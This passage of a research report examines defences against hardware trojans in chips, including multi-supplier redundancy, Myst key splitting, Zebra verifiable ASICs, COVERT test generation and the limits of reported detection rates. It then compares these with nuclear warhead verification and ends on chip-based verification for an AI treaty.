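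Independent suppliers are especially scarce for advanced chips. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries and reported that only four were expected to be able to manufacture at 14 nanometres or below. They considered collusion a distinct possibility.

Suppose each supplier's chip has a probability p of containing a trojan, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of k chips is clean is then:

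1 − p^k

Mavroudis and colleagues use this formula to choose the number of suppliers. If p is 10%, three suppliers give 99.9%. But if there is also a probability c that one attacker reaches every supplier at once, the chance that all the chips contain trojans becomes:

c + (1 − c)p^k

When c is 2%, the risk is about 2.1% with three suppliers and 2.0% with ten. After the first few suppliers, finding ones that are separate from each other matters more than adding another. The researchers acknowledge that buyers of commercial chips can't easily estimate p, and c is probably even harder.

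### Splitting a key among untrusted chips

Running the same task on several chips gives each a copy of any secret involved, so a single trojaned chip can leak an encryption key. Mavroudis and colleagues criticize an earlier proposal by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby on these grounds, since it replicates computations on different commercial processors. In Myst, the system from Mavroudis and colleagues, each chip holds only a share of the key. The key stays secret as long as one chip in the group is free of trojans, even if nobody knows which one.

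For example, suppose the key is 17 and the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits of any sum. Three chips hold the shares 62, 81 and 74, which add up to 217, giving 17. An attacker who learns the first two shares still knows nothing about the key, because the third could be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different key.

In Myst, the chips create the key together, so it never exists in one place:

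1. Each chip picks a random secret number x_i and calculates Y_i = x_i · G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Cryptographers assume that nobody can work back from Y_i to x_i in a practical time.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of Y_i, a short digest that commits it to the value without revealing it.
3. Once every chip has all the hashes, the chips exchange their Y_i values and check them against the hashes.
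4. The sum of the Y_i values is the public key, Y. The matching private key is x, the sum of the secret numbers, which no chip ever holds.

Without the second step, a trojaned chip could wait for the other chips' values and then choose its own to cancel them out, producing a public key whose private key the attacker already knew.

To encrypt a message M, the sender picks a random number r and calculates C₁ = r · G and C₂ = M + r · Y. To decrypt it, each chip multiplies C₁ by its own share and returns −x_i · C₁. The computer that requested the decryption, called the host, adds these results to C₂:

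C₂ − x · C₁ = M + r · Y − x · r · G = M

The last two terms cancel because Y = x · G. Myst also splits the work of signing documents and generating random numbers. Each chip supplies its own random number, and the host combines them. One sound generator is enough to make the result unpredictable, even if the others contain a dopant trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed.

The key stays secret as long as one chip is clean, but a compromised chip can stop the group from working by withholding its share. The operator can reduce this risk by requiring only some of the shares. If any three of five chips can decrypt a message, the system still works when two withhold their shares, but three compromised chips can pool theirs to recover the key. A compromised chip can also spoil the decryption by returning a wrong share. To prevent this, the researchers suggest that each chip provide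 a proof that its share is correct.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype was a circuit board with 120 smartcards in 40 groups of three, each group combining cards from different manufacturers. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, and enlarging the group to as many as ten chips added less than 0.8%, because the chips work at the same time. Signing took about 517 milliseconds for any group size, not counting 169 milliseconds of preparation done in advance. Generating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. With every group running, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

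The small overhead is in time only. Three chips do the work of one, so the same 120 cards working separately could decrypt about three times as many messages.

The signing protocol later turned out to have a flaw. Dufka, Sedlacek and Svenda (2022) report in *SHINE* that an attacker can forge signatures if enough signing sessions overlap, because Myst prepares random values in advance as a shortcut. They designed a replacement and measured its performance on five smartcard models. Using chips from different manufacturers doesn't protect against this kind of flaw, because every chip follows the same protocol.

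The operator also has to load sound software onto the cards and choose independent suppliers. Mavroudis and colleagues say that if one company designed all the chips, Myst protects only against changes made during manufacture. The host needs protection too, because malware on it can read decrypted messages and request signatures, though it can't extract the key.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

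Myst handles only cryptographic operations. *Verifiable ASICs* (an ASIC is a custom chip) presents Zebra, Wahby and colleagues' system for checking other calculations. An untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, called the prover, and a trusted but older foundry makes a slow one, called the verifier. The prover returns each answer with evidence that it is correct, and the verifier checks that evidence with less work than repeating the calculation.

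Zebra treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier starts with the prover's claimed output and uses random questions to turn it into a claim about the previous layer. It repeats this until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier already has. Each step uses the sum-check protocol.

Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab over the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1. The correct sum is 11.

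1. The prover adds up the cases for b and leaves a as a variable, t. This gives F(t) = 7t + 2. The verifier checks that F(0) + F(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5, and calculates F(5) = 37. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends g(5, t) = 15t + 11. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 37, picks a random value for b, say 4, and gets 71.
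4. The verifier calculates g(5, 4) directly. It is also 71, so the verifier accepts the claim.

A trojaned prover that claimed a sum of 12 would need a different formula for the first step, such as 8t + 2. At t = 5 this gives 42 instead of 37, so the next round would start with another false claim. The wrong formula matches the right one only at t = 0, and the prover can't predict which value of t the verifier will pick.

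Four cases save no work, but a real layer may contain thousands of operations. Zebra also uses arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number, which leaves a cheating prover almost no chance of a lucky match. Wahby and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer:

(log₂|y| + 5d · log₂G) / p

Here |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer and p the prime. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, as many outputs as operations in a layer, and p = 2^61 − 1, the limit is about 6 in 10^16. It holds whatever the foundry did to the prover, provided the prover has no advance access to the questions and can't interfere with the verifier. None of the side-channel methods offers a comparable guarantee.

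### When the proof is worth its cost

Producing the evidence takes far more work than the calculation itself. The system makes sense only if the two chips together cost less than running the calculation on a trusted chip, which requires three things:

- **A large technology gap.** The prover's process has to be more than a decade ahead of the verifier's. The main comparisons paired a 7-nanometre prover with a 350-nanometre verifier.
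- **A large calculation.** It needs tens of thousands of operations, many of which can run in parallel.
- **Suitable arithmetic.** Additions and multiplications work well. Comparisons, operations on single bits and memory look-ups can make the calculation much larger.

Zebra performed two to three times better than the trusted chip on large number-theoretic transforms, a relative of the Fourier transform, and about twice as well on several hundred simultaneous elliptic-curve multiplications. These figures come from simulations and models, not manufactured chips. Even where Zebra beats the trusted chip, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the fast chip unchecked.

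The comparison also left out the work of preparing the verifier's questions. A trusted party has to prepare them in advance and deliver them on an encrypted drive. At 10,000 calculations a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) called the assumption of daily deliveries "preposterous" in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* and designed a successor, Giraffe, that accounts for this work. In simulations, Giraffe used less energy than the trusted chip once it ran about 30 copies of the same calculation in parallel. It still needs a large technology gap, and its advantage in manufacturing cost is less reliable.

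*Game of Coding* (2026) reports that most systems of this kind still need exact wrap-around arithmetic, which makes them inefficient for approximate calculations.

A buyer with a trusted processor could instead use it to repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations later. Rechecking 1% of the answers would catch a trojan that gave 300 wrong ones about 95% of the time, but would miss a single wrong answer 99% of the time. This takes much less computation than a proof and works for any repeatable calculation, but it suits only systems that can tolerate a few errors before someone notices.

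### Triggering rare events in commercial processors

Buyers of finished processors usually can't add any of this hardware to the chip. *COVERT* describes how they can search for trojans with ordinary programs. It assumes that an attacker will build a trigger from events that rarely happen inside the processor, such as a particular memory error, and that processors with similar instruction sets share many of these events.

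The researchers ran standard programs on a simulation of an open-source processor, mor1kx Cappuccino, and looked for signals that rarely changed or rarely took one of their values. A language model described the event behind each signal and wrote a program to cause it. If the program failed, the model received the error and tried again. The researchers then ran the finished programs on two other processors, whose internal designs they treated as unknown when writing the tests.

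| Processor | Part | Rare events triggered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marocchino | Instruction fetch | 62 of 78 | 79% |
| Marocchino | Instruction decoding | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino | Arithmetic | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Marocchino | Memory access | 85 of 107 | 79% |
| Marocchino | Control | 74 of 86 | 86% |
| PicoRV32 | Whole processor | 86 of 101 | 85% |

The table covers signals with a rarity score of 5% or less. On Marocchino, coverage of triggers that combine several events ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part.

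These are good activation rates for tests written from a different design, but they aren't trojan detection rates. The "commercial" processors were open-source designs running in simulation, where the researchers could see whether an event had occurred, which a buyer testing a sealed chip couldn't do. The researchers didn't insert a working trojan, and a 5% threshold includes events far more common than a match with a secret 64-bit value.

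*COVERT* also doesn't explain how a tester would recognise a wrong result. Its "golden reference trace" is a recording of the simulated processor running an empty program. The trace was used to check whether a test program had triggered its event, not whether the program's output was right. A buyer could get expected outputs from a software emulator, though Thomas and colleagues found bugs in the emulators they tested. The buyer could also run the same programs on processors from other vendors, which would combine *COVERT*'s test programs with the comparison in *RISCover*.

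### Correct answers and leaked secrets

The wireless trojans described earlier leaked a key while the encrypted data stayed correct, so comparing that data with another chip's would show no difference, and a proof of correct encryption would still be valid. Wahby and colleagues assume that the buyer isolates the prover from everything except the verifier, perhaps with a separate power supply and shielding, and they leave removing hidden channels to other research.

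| Method | What the buyer still has to trust | Can a trojaned chip leak secrets unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between suppliers | The device that compares the answers, and enough suppliers that fail independently | Yes, because every chip handles the secrets |
| Myst | The operator, the software, the host and at least one chip in each group | Only its own share of the key, if the operator requires every share |
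| Zebra and Giraffe | The verifier, its secret questions and the prover's isolation | Yes, if the isolation is imperfect |
| *COVERT* | Whoever supplies the correct outputs | Yes |

A chip can also leak a secret through its ordinary output if more than one answer is correct. For example, many encryption schemes add a random number to each message, and a trojan could generate numbers that reveal part of the key to someone who knows the pattern. Two clean chips would also generate different random numbers, so a mismatch between their outputs wouldn't be suspicious. Looking for leaks through radio signals or power use requires side-channel measurements, which need their own reference.

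## How much do the reported detection rates prove?

Reported detection rates exceed 90% for many of these methods, but they were measured on trojans that researchers built or imitated. According to *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023), nobody has publicly reported a real hardware trojan attack, so the research rests on assumptions about what an attacker would do. A reported rate is useful to a buyer only if those assumptions fit the buyer's chips and the attackers the buyer faces.

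### Simulations, FPGAs and custom chips

Most experiments use simulated circuits, FPGAs or custom chips, and each reproduces a different part of a foundry attack.

| Platform | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of chips and almost any kind of trojan | Measurement noise and process variation that the researchers didn't model |
| FPGA | Real silicon, real noise and real differences between chips | Changes to masks, layout or doping |
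| Custom chip | A trojan that a production line has built into the circuit | A hostile foundry, and usually a modern process and large numbers |

In a simulation, the researchers decide how much clean chips vary, and a small trojan is easier to find if they allow less variation. Shakya and colleagues found that the amount of variation allowed differed greatly between studies, as did the sizes of the circuits and trojans. Some studies gave only a detection rate, while others gave false positives and false negatives or the coverage of their tests. Readers therefore can't rank the methods by comparing the reported figures.

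An FPGA experiment starts with a golden reference, which the buyer of a custom chip doesn't have. A configuration file determines which circuit an FPGA contains. The researchers load a configuration they know is clean, because they wrote it, and record the board's measurements. Then they load a version with a trojan and record again. They can load both versions onto the same board, which makes the process variation identical in the two recordings. The buyer can't do this with a custom chip, because the foundry has fixed its circuit permanently.

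The FPGA trojan also uses the same ready-made logic as the rest of the design, so it doesn't represent a change made during manufacture. Unless the researchers fix the position of the main circuit, the design software may rearrange it when they add the trojan, and the test may detect the rearrangement. Shakya and colleagues say that their FPGA examples represent only trojans inserted by a hostile supplier of circuit blocks. They left the study of trojans in the FPGA's own silicon for future work.

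Custom chips give the best evidence, but they are expensive, so researchers usually make only a few designs, often in old processes. An honest foundry makes the clean and infected versions to order, and the researchers know which is which. Some custom chips only imitate trojans. *TPAD* used test chips of this kind and reports detecting 99.998% of one class of trojan. That class excludes attacks that require detailed knowledge of the design, even though a foundry has the whole layout.

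Results from one platform may not hold on another. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019) describes the same kind of trojan on FPGAs and on custom chips made in 65- and 90-nanometre processes. The researchers found the custom version harder to implement and test because custom chips run much faster.

### The Trust-Hub benchmarks

Shakya and colleagues built the Trust-Hub collection so that researchers could compare methods on the same trojans. By 2017 it had 91 benchmarks. In a breakdown of 88 of them, an attacker adds 80 of the trojans during design and only 8 during manufacture, although golden reference research is mainly about the foundry. The documentation gives each trojan's exact location, and some benchmarks include a clean version of the circuit. Shakya and colleagues warn researchers to use the location only after the test, because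 knowing it earlier could bias the method.

Both the trojans and the circuits are small. Shakya and colleagues analysed ten trojans in circuits of about 5,000 to 63,000 cells. Nine were between 0.13% and 1.3% of the size of the clean circuit, and the tenth was 11%. On a chip with 100 million cells, even a trojan of 0.13% would have 130,000 cells, about a hundred times the number of gates in the login backdoor described earlier.

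Size isn't a reliable guide to difficulty, so Shakya and colleagues also give each trojan a score:

detectability = √(s² + c²)

In this score, s is the switching activity per cell in the trojan divided by the activity per cell in the clean circuit, and c is the electrical load the trojan adds divided by the load on the most heavily loaded path it affects. A higher score means the trojan is easier to detect. The same 12-cell trojan scored between 0.30 and 1.08 in four positions in a network controller. Three different trojans in another circuit scored 0.014, 1.26 and 2.85. An average detection rate across trojans this varied depends heavily on which ones the researchers include.

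Krieg checked 83 of the 106 benchmarks available by 2023 to see whether each trojan worked as documented, did harm, stayed hidden and remained after software converted the design code into a circuit. Only three trojans met all four requirements. In one encryption circuit, the trigger was supposed to fire only after four particular inputs in order. It did so in a simulation of the design code, but after conversion to gates it fired as soon as the circuit came out of reset. Some trojans disappeared during conversion, and for others Krieg could not find an input that set off the trigger.

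The figure of three in 83 probably overstates the problem. Krieg assumes that the attacker is hiding a trojan in a purchased circuit block, and counts extra files and inconsistent indentation as signs of one. Neither matters to someone who measures a finished chip. Several serial-port benchmarks failed only because the original circuit couldn't send data, although their trojans worked. Faulty triggers are more serious, because a trojan that is always active, or can never act, is a poor substitute for a dormant one.

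Other researchers object to the collection's size. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) argues that reliably estimating a method's coverage requires many more trojans than Trust-Hub's fixed set contains. Popryho and colleagues point out that industrial designs can have millions of connections, while public benchmarks are much smaller and handmade.

The limited choice matters most for trained classifiers, which usually learn from Trust-Hub, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024). A classifier can learn peculiarities of that collection. In one circuit from Xiao and colleagues' netlists, for example, all 30 half-adders (small circuits that add two bits) belonged to the trojan. Removing this clue changed the scores only slightly. The held-out tests showed that reused circuits inflated the scores much more.

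### False alarms when few chips are infected

Experiments often include as many infected chips as clean ones, but a real order may contain very few infected chips. In that case, most chips that fail the test can be clean.

Du and colleagues reported 94.1% detection and 0.9% false alarms for their simulated arithmetic unit. If a buyer applied a test with these rates to 100,000 chips, of which 100 contained a trojan, the test would flag about 94 of the infected chips and about 899 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 9.5% of the flagged chips would contain a trojan.

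In general, if d is the detection rate, a the false-alarm rate and f the infected share of the order, the probability that a flagged chip is infected is:

df / (df + a(1 − f))

| Infected chips in an order of 100,000 | Infected chips flagged | Clean chips flagged | Share of flagged chips that are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,050 | 450 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,410 | 810 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 941 | 891 | 51% |
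| 100 | 94 | 899 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 0% |

The buyer sees only the total number of flagged chips, which is 993 if 100 chips are infected and 900 if none are. To tell these cases apart, the buyer has to know the false-alarm rate very accurately. If it is 1% rather than 0.9%, a clean order produces about 1,000 alarms. Du and colleagues' 0.9% comes from only 500 simulated chips, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. Estimates from small experiments on real hardware are even less certain. If 50 clean chips produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

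A single accuracy figure doesn't show this problem. *Netlist‑Level Design and Evaluation of Stealthy Hardware Trojans* reports 99.26% accuracy in separating clean circuits from infected ones. In the order with 100 infected chips, a test that passed every chip would be 99.9% accurate but would miss all 100.

The same problem affects searches for individual trojan gates. Hasegawa and colleagues trained a classifier that found 82.6% of the trojan gates in Trust-Hub netlists but also flagged about half of the clean gates. Whitten and colleagues calculate from Hasegawa's published counts that only 5.13% of the flagged gates belonged to a trojan.

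### What a second test adds

The buyer can test the 993 flagged chips again and reject only those that fail both tests. If the second test has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 89 infected chips and 8 clean ones fail both, so about 92% of the rejected chips are infected. But the number of infected chips that pass rises from about 6 to 11.

Independent errors are hard to achieve. A clean chip with unusually leaky transistors may draw more current and give off stronger emissions, so power and emissions tests may both flag it. If 20% of the clean chips that fail the first test also fail the second, about 180 clean chips fail both, and only a third of the rejected chips are infected. Two tests can also share a faulty reference, such as an inaccurate process model from the foundry.

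A buyer who worries more about missed trojans can reject every chip that fails either test. If the tests' errors are independent, this would probably catch all 100 infected chips, but it would also raise about 1,790 false alarms. A trojan too small for one side-channel test to detect may well be too small for another, so the buyer should expect more misses than this calculation gives.

A second test that works on a different principle, such as taking chips apart, is more valuable. If the buyer picks chips at random from the whole order, they need to take apart about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including an infected one. If they pick from the 993 flagged chips, they need only about 30. The first test is therefore worth running even though nine in ten of its alarms are false, provided the laboratory can recognise the trojan.

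### Opponents who know the test

These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but an attacker who knows how the test works can choose a trojan the test is likely to miss, such as a swap between two look-alike cells.

A foundry often knows how its chips will be checked for trojans. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin) notes that production tests take place at the foundry, so an attacker there can see the input patterns and design a trojan that they don't activate. Researchers also publish their detection methods, and some have published trojans that evade standard detectors. *Ten years of hardware Trojans* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2020) reviews the field from the attacker's side and treats resistance to detection as one of the main features of a trojan's design. A detection rate measured only on familiar trojans therefore probably overstates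 how well a method would detect those of a competent, hostile foundry.

Choosing the sample and the test inputs only after the chips arrive keeps some details secret, but it doesn't help against trojans that the method can't detect under any conditions.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs separate teams for attack and defence. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planned such a test for its Trust in Integrated Circuits programme. According to Sally Adee's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008), an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Electronic Warfare News reposted, one group made the test chips, another devised malicious changes, three more looked for the changes, and a final group judged the results.

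According to OODA Loop's *Closing the Backdoor* (2008), the aim was to detect 90% of sabotaged chips with as few false positives as possible. DARPA's *TRUST* page sets out three one-year phases, with more transistors to examine, less time, and stricter limits on missed detections and false alarms in each successive phase. If one chip in 1,000 were infected and a test detected 90% of infected chips, its false-alarm rate would have to be at most about 0.09% for at least half of the flagged chips to be infected.

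The attackers' changes also have to be secret from the defenders. At a contest in 2013, teams tried to hide backdoors from FANCI, the program that looks for wires with unusually little influence on a circuit. The teams could write their own circuits, so the defenders had no clean version for comparison. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues report in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* that FANCI found all the rarely active backdoors but only a few of the frequently active ones. They recommend combining FANCI with functional tests, which are better at finding backdoors that act often.

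However, every design in the contest contained exactly one backdoor, so we can't tell from the results how often the defenders would have flagged a clean design. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more realistic version of the problem, in which the defender doesn't know whether a circuit is infected. A fair test should include clean chips, and some batches should contain only clean ones.

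The contest also used design files instead of chips. Puschner and colleagues' two-team study used fabricated chips and undisclosed changes, but the changes were in the layout files. A test of the foundry problem should have the attackers make their changes before manufacture and give the defenders only what a real buyer would have.

The defenders also need to report what they missed. Dorschel and colleagues explain that the earlier study couldn't separate the effects of the attackers' choices, the image quality and the cell library. Because Puschner and colleagues had published their images and their misses, other researchers could investigate the cause.

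Finally, the test has to include enough chips. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, the defenders would have to test about 30,000 clean chips without a false alarm. To show with the same confidence that the detection rate is above 90%, they would only have to test 29 infected chips and detect the trojan in every one. But those 29 chips should contain different trojans, chosen by attackers who know the method, because detecting 29 copies of one trojan shows only that the method can detect that trojan.

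## How has nuclear arms control established a genuine reference?

States that distrust each other have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector who isn't allowed to see a warhead's design can compare its radiation with that of a reference warhead, but then someone has to show that the reference is real. The strongest proposal is to take the reference from a randomly chosen missile that is ready for use. The inspector also has to trust the measuring equipment. Researchers have proposed taking apart a duplicate of the equipment, or using electronics so old that nobody could have sabotaged them with inspections in mind.

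### Templates and golden warheads

US–Russian treaties have limited deployed weapons by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check individual ones. Otherwise a state could hand over a dummy for dismantling and keep the real weapon.

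The state that owns the warhead, called the host, won't show inspectors the raw measurements, because they reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how it is arranged. The equipment therefore includes an information barrier, which analyses the data and displays only "pass" or "fail".

In the template approach, a detector counts the gamma rays from a reference warhead at different energies. These counts form the template, and another item passes if its counts are close enough. This is much like fingerprinting a chip. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, report that the template in a leading American system, TRIS, has only 16 numbers. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, reports that in demonstrations at Pantex, a US warhead plant, templates clearly distinguished different types of weapons and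 components. Telling apart individual items of the same type was very difficult.

Researchers call the reference a "golden warhead". Yan and Glaser consider its authenticity the most fundamental challenge of the whole approach.

### Where the golden warhead comes from

Yan and Glaser suggest choosing the reference warhead at random from those that the host has declared as deployed on missiles or held in its arsenal. The designers of CIVET, an early template system, likewise assumed that the first template could come from a weapon on a delivery system, according to NNSA (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

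A deployed missile is a good source for a reference warhead because a host that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defences. If the inspectors choose the missile, the host can only be certain of supplying a dummy if every missile carries one. But this is evidence about the host's incentives, not a measurement of what the warhead contains.

The inspectors then have to make sure that nobody swaps the warhead before they measure it. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a 2009 exercise in which inspectors used seals covered in glitter and glue. They photographed the random pattern on each seal and checked it again later.

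The template needs protection too. The host won't let inspectors take it home, because it contains secrets, and the inspectors don't want to leave it where the host could alter it. CIVET's designers proposed encrypting it with two keys, so that neither side could read or change it alone. Glaser and colleagues proposed storing it on punched cards instead. Masks with holes in agreed places would show inspectors some of the numbers and hide the rest.

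Good custody after selection doesn't show where the warhead was before. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that a complete solution would require classified knowledge of how the host has guarded its stockpile, and leaves the question open. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way for states to verify records of where warheads are without disclosing sensitive details. Such records can help with custody, but they can't show that the object in a container is a warhead.

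### Checking general attributes instead

Inspectors can do without a reference warhead by checking a few agreed properties, called attributes. A system that Russian scientists designed with American support checked for plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. Inspectors can test this kind of equipment with unclassified material, and nobody has to store a secret template.

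The test is weaker because many objects can have the same attributes. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the two sides agree on thresholds, the host knows exactly what it can remove without detection. If a warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold was 2 kilograms, the host could keep almost half. Measuring the attributes is also difficult. NNSA reports that in joint US–UK trials, no single technique could confirm all the attributes a state might declare.

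Tewell lists attribute measurements as one way to establish a template, but the template would then have the same weakness as those measurements. If inspectors accepted a plain lump of plutonium as the reference because it passed the attribute test, every similar lump would match it. A chip treated as golden because it passed functional tests has the same problem.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

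Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a comparison that never produces a readable image of the warhead. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The two sides agree on the number of neutrons that every point on a detector should have counted by the end, such as 5,000.
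2. The host secretly preloads two detector arrays with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. Where 3,200 neutrons would pass through the reference, the host preloads 1,800 counts.
3. The inspector randomly decides which array to use on the reference and which on the item under test.
4. A neutron source shines through each object and adds its counts to the array behind it. If both objects match the negative, every point ends up at about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank image.

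Suppose the host has removed some plutonium, so that 3,500 neutrons pass through at one point instead of 3,200. The total there is then 5,300 instead of 5,000. Random variation is about 71 counts (the square root of 5,000), so a difference of 300 stands out. In Glaser and colleagues' 2012 simulations of an earlier version, the comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

A host with a fake warhead could preload one array to suit the fake, but the inspector has an even chance of using that array on the real warhead. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. The exact chance of catching the fake within five rounds is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%.

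The method still needs a genuine reference. Princeton University quoted Glaser in 2013 as saying, "You just need to know that one warhead is good". A panel at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the proposal and found no way around this requirement. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues write in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that all the host's items could match each other and also match an empty container. Similarly, comparing chips can't reveal a trojan that is the same in every chip.

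The proposal also makes custody harder, because the reference warhead itself has to be present at every inspection, whereas an ordinary template needs only a stored measurement. The panel wanted inspectors to see the equipment reject a fake, but this demonstration could leak the design, because a failed comparison reveals part of the secret negative.

Later proposals still depend on a reference. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) uses a different neutron measurement but also starts from a template that someone has already authenticated.

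### Taking a duplicate detector apart

The host and the inspector must also trust the measuring equipment. The host worries that it will record secrets, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch will turn on the green light regardless of what is measured, so each wants to be the last to examine it in private.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a procedure that could satisfy both:

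1. The two sides design the equipment together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host checks several identical units to make sure they can't leak secrets.
3. The inspector randomly picks one unit for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspector's laboratory examines the second unit in any way it likes and compares it with the agreed design.
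5. Both sides test the first unit together and then use it on the warhead.

A host that tampers with only some of the units succeeds if the inspector uses an altered unit and takes home a clean one. With ten units, its best choice is to alter five, which gives it a 28% chance. If the inspector takes home three units instead of one, the host's best chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises an altered unit.

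Earlier, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues had warned in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection changes the authentication problem but does not solve it. Inspectors get more time and better access, but they still have to find any alteration and know that nobody changed either unit after the selection. The researchers recommend building equipment from small modules, which are easier to take home.

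Norway and the United Kingdom jointly designed and built two prototypes from ordinary commercial parts, with a green light for a pass and a red one for a fail. The inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one that was removed. Both prototypes worked in the 2009 exercise, in which a cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon. However, the inspectors didn't authenticate the equipment that the host supplied during the exercise, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether they would have caught a cheating host.

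### A detector with a 1970s processor

A duplicate is hard to check if it contains modern electronics. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) states that after 30 years of research nobody had demonstrated a system that both sides could accept, and attributes this to a lack of trust in the electronics.

One detector for nuclear arms inspections is built around an Apple IIe home computer and its MOS 6502 processor, a 1970s design. Its builders argue that nobody making such a chip decades ago could plausibly have planted a backdoor for an inspection system that didn't yet exist. The processor is also simple, with only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed one, worked out its complete circuit and built replicas, so an inspector has a published reference that neither side in a treaty created.

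The computer reads pulses from a standard gamma-ray detector through two custom-built cards. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then compares the counts with the template:

χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i

Here M_i is the measured count in range i, T_i is the template's count in that range, and the sum covers all 12 ranges. If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the item has 10,300, that range adds 9 to the score. An item that differs from the template only by random noise should score about 12. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 and noted that the two sides would have to negotiate the actual limit.

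The experiment used a small cobalt-60 source as the genuine item, and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a false one. Across 150 measurements of each, the scores clearly separated the two. This is good evidence that a very old processor can distinguish a genuine item from a false one. But every genuine measurement came from the same cobalt source, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores would vary between real warheads of the same type.

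The argument from age doesn't cover the new cards, which include a commercial power module and a chip that converts the detector's signals into numbers. Companies also still make the 6502, so a host could supply a recent, altered copy. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a processor's age or to compare its circuit with the known design using X-rays. The X-ray comparison could still miss a change in doping that left the visible circuit intact.

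### What carries over to chips

Choosing duplicates at random works at least as well for chips as for warheads, because a foundry makes thousands of nominally identical copies. The buyer can also destroy some of them to see what is inside, which a host would never let an inspector do to a warhead.

A chip picked at random from the manufacturer's own systems is less certain to be genuine than a warhead picked from a missile, even though the other side relies on both. A dummy warhead is useless to its owner, but a trojaned chip works normally until something triggers it. A state that knew the trigger could use such chips in its own computers at little risk.

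Warhead verification also requires much less precision than trojan detection. A template of 12 or 16 numbers can be enough for warheads because a useful fake would probably be missing a substantial amount of nuclear material. A trojan's effect can be smaller than the normal differences between clean chips.

A 6502 could do a small job that both sides need to trust, such as comparing short outputs from two suppliers' chips or running a simple statistical test on a tester's measurements. It is far too slow to repeat a modern chip's calculations.

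The number of items matters too. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* puts the US and Russian arsenals at about 13,000 nuclear weapons in 2019. If each measurement took two and a half minutes, one detector running continuously could measure them all in just over three weeks, but would need almost five years for a million chips. Chips are also harder to keep under seal, because owners install them in many places and replace them when they fail.

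Finally, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron assume that both sides want the agreement to work. They expect a host not to abuse its position because it will be the inspector on the next visit. A buyer and a foundry usually don't take turns inspecting each other, but two states that depended on each other's chips might.

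## Which reference could parties to an AI treaty accept as clean?

Rival states could probably agree on a clean reference for a small monitoring chip more easily than for the powerful AI chips it monitors. They could design the small chip together, inspect samples of it, or each supply their own version. Researchers have proposed several such arrangements since 2024, but all of them require some trust and give at least one party a way to block the agreement.

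### Why a treaty might depend on chips

Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check compliance with rules on such large-scale computing. One rule might require developers to test, before releasing a new model widely, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Inspectors would then need to know which models, data and code the chips had used.

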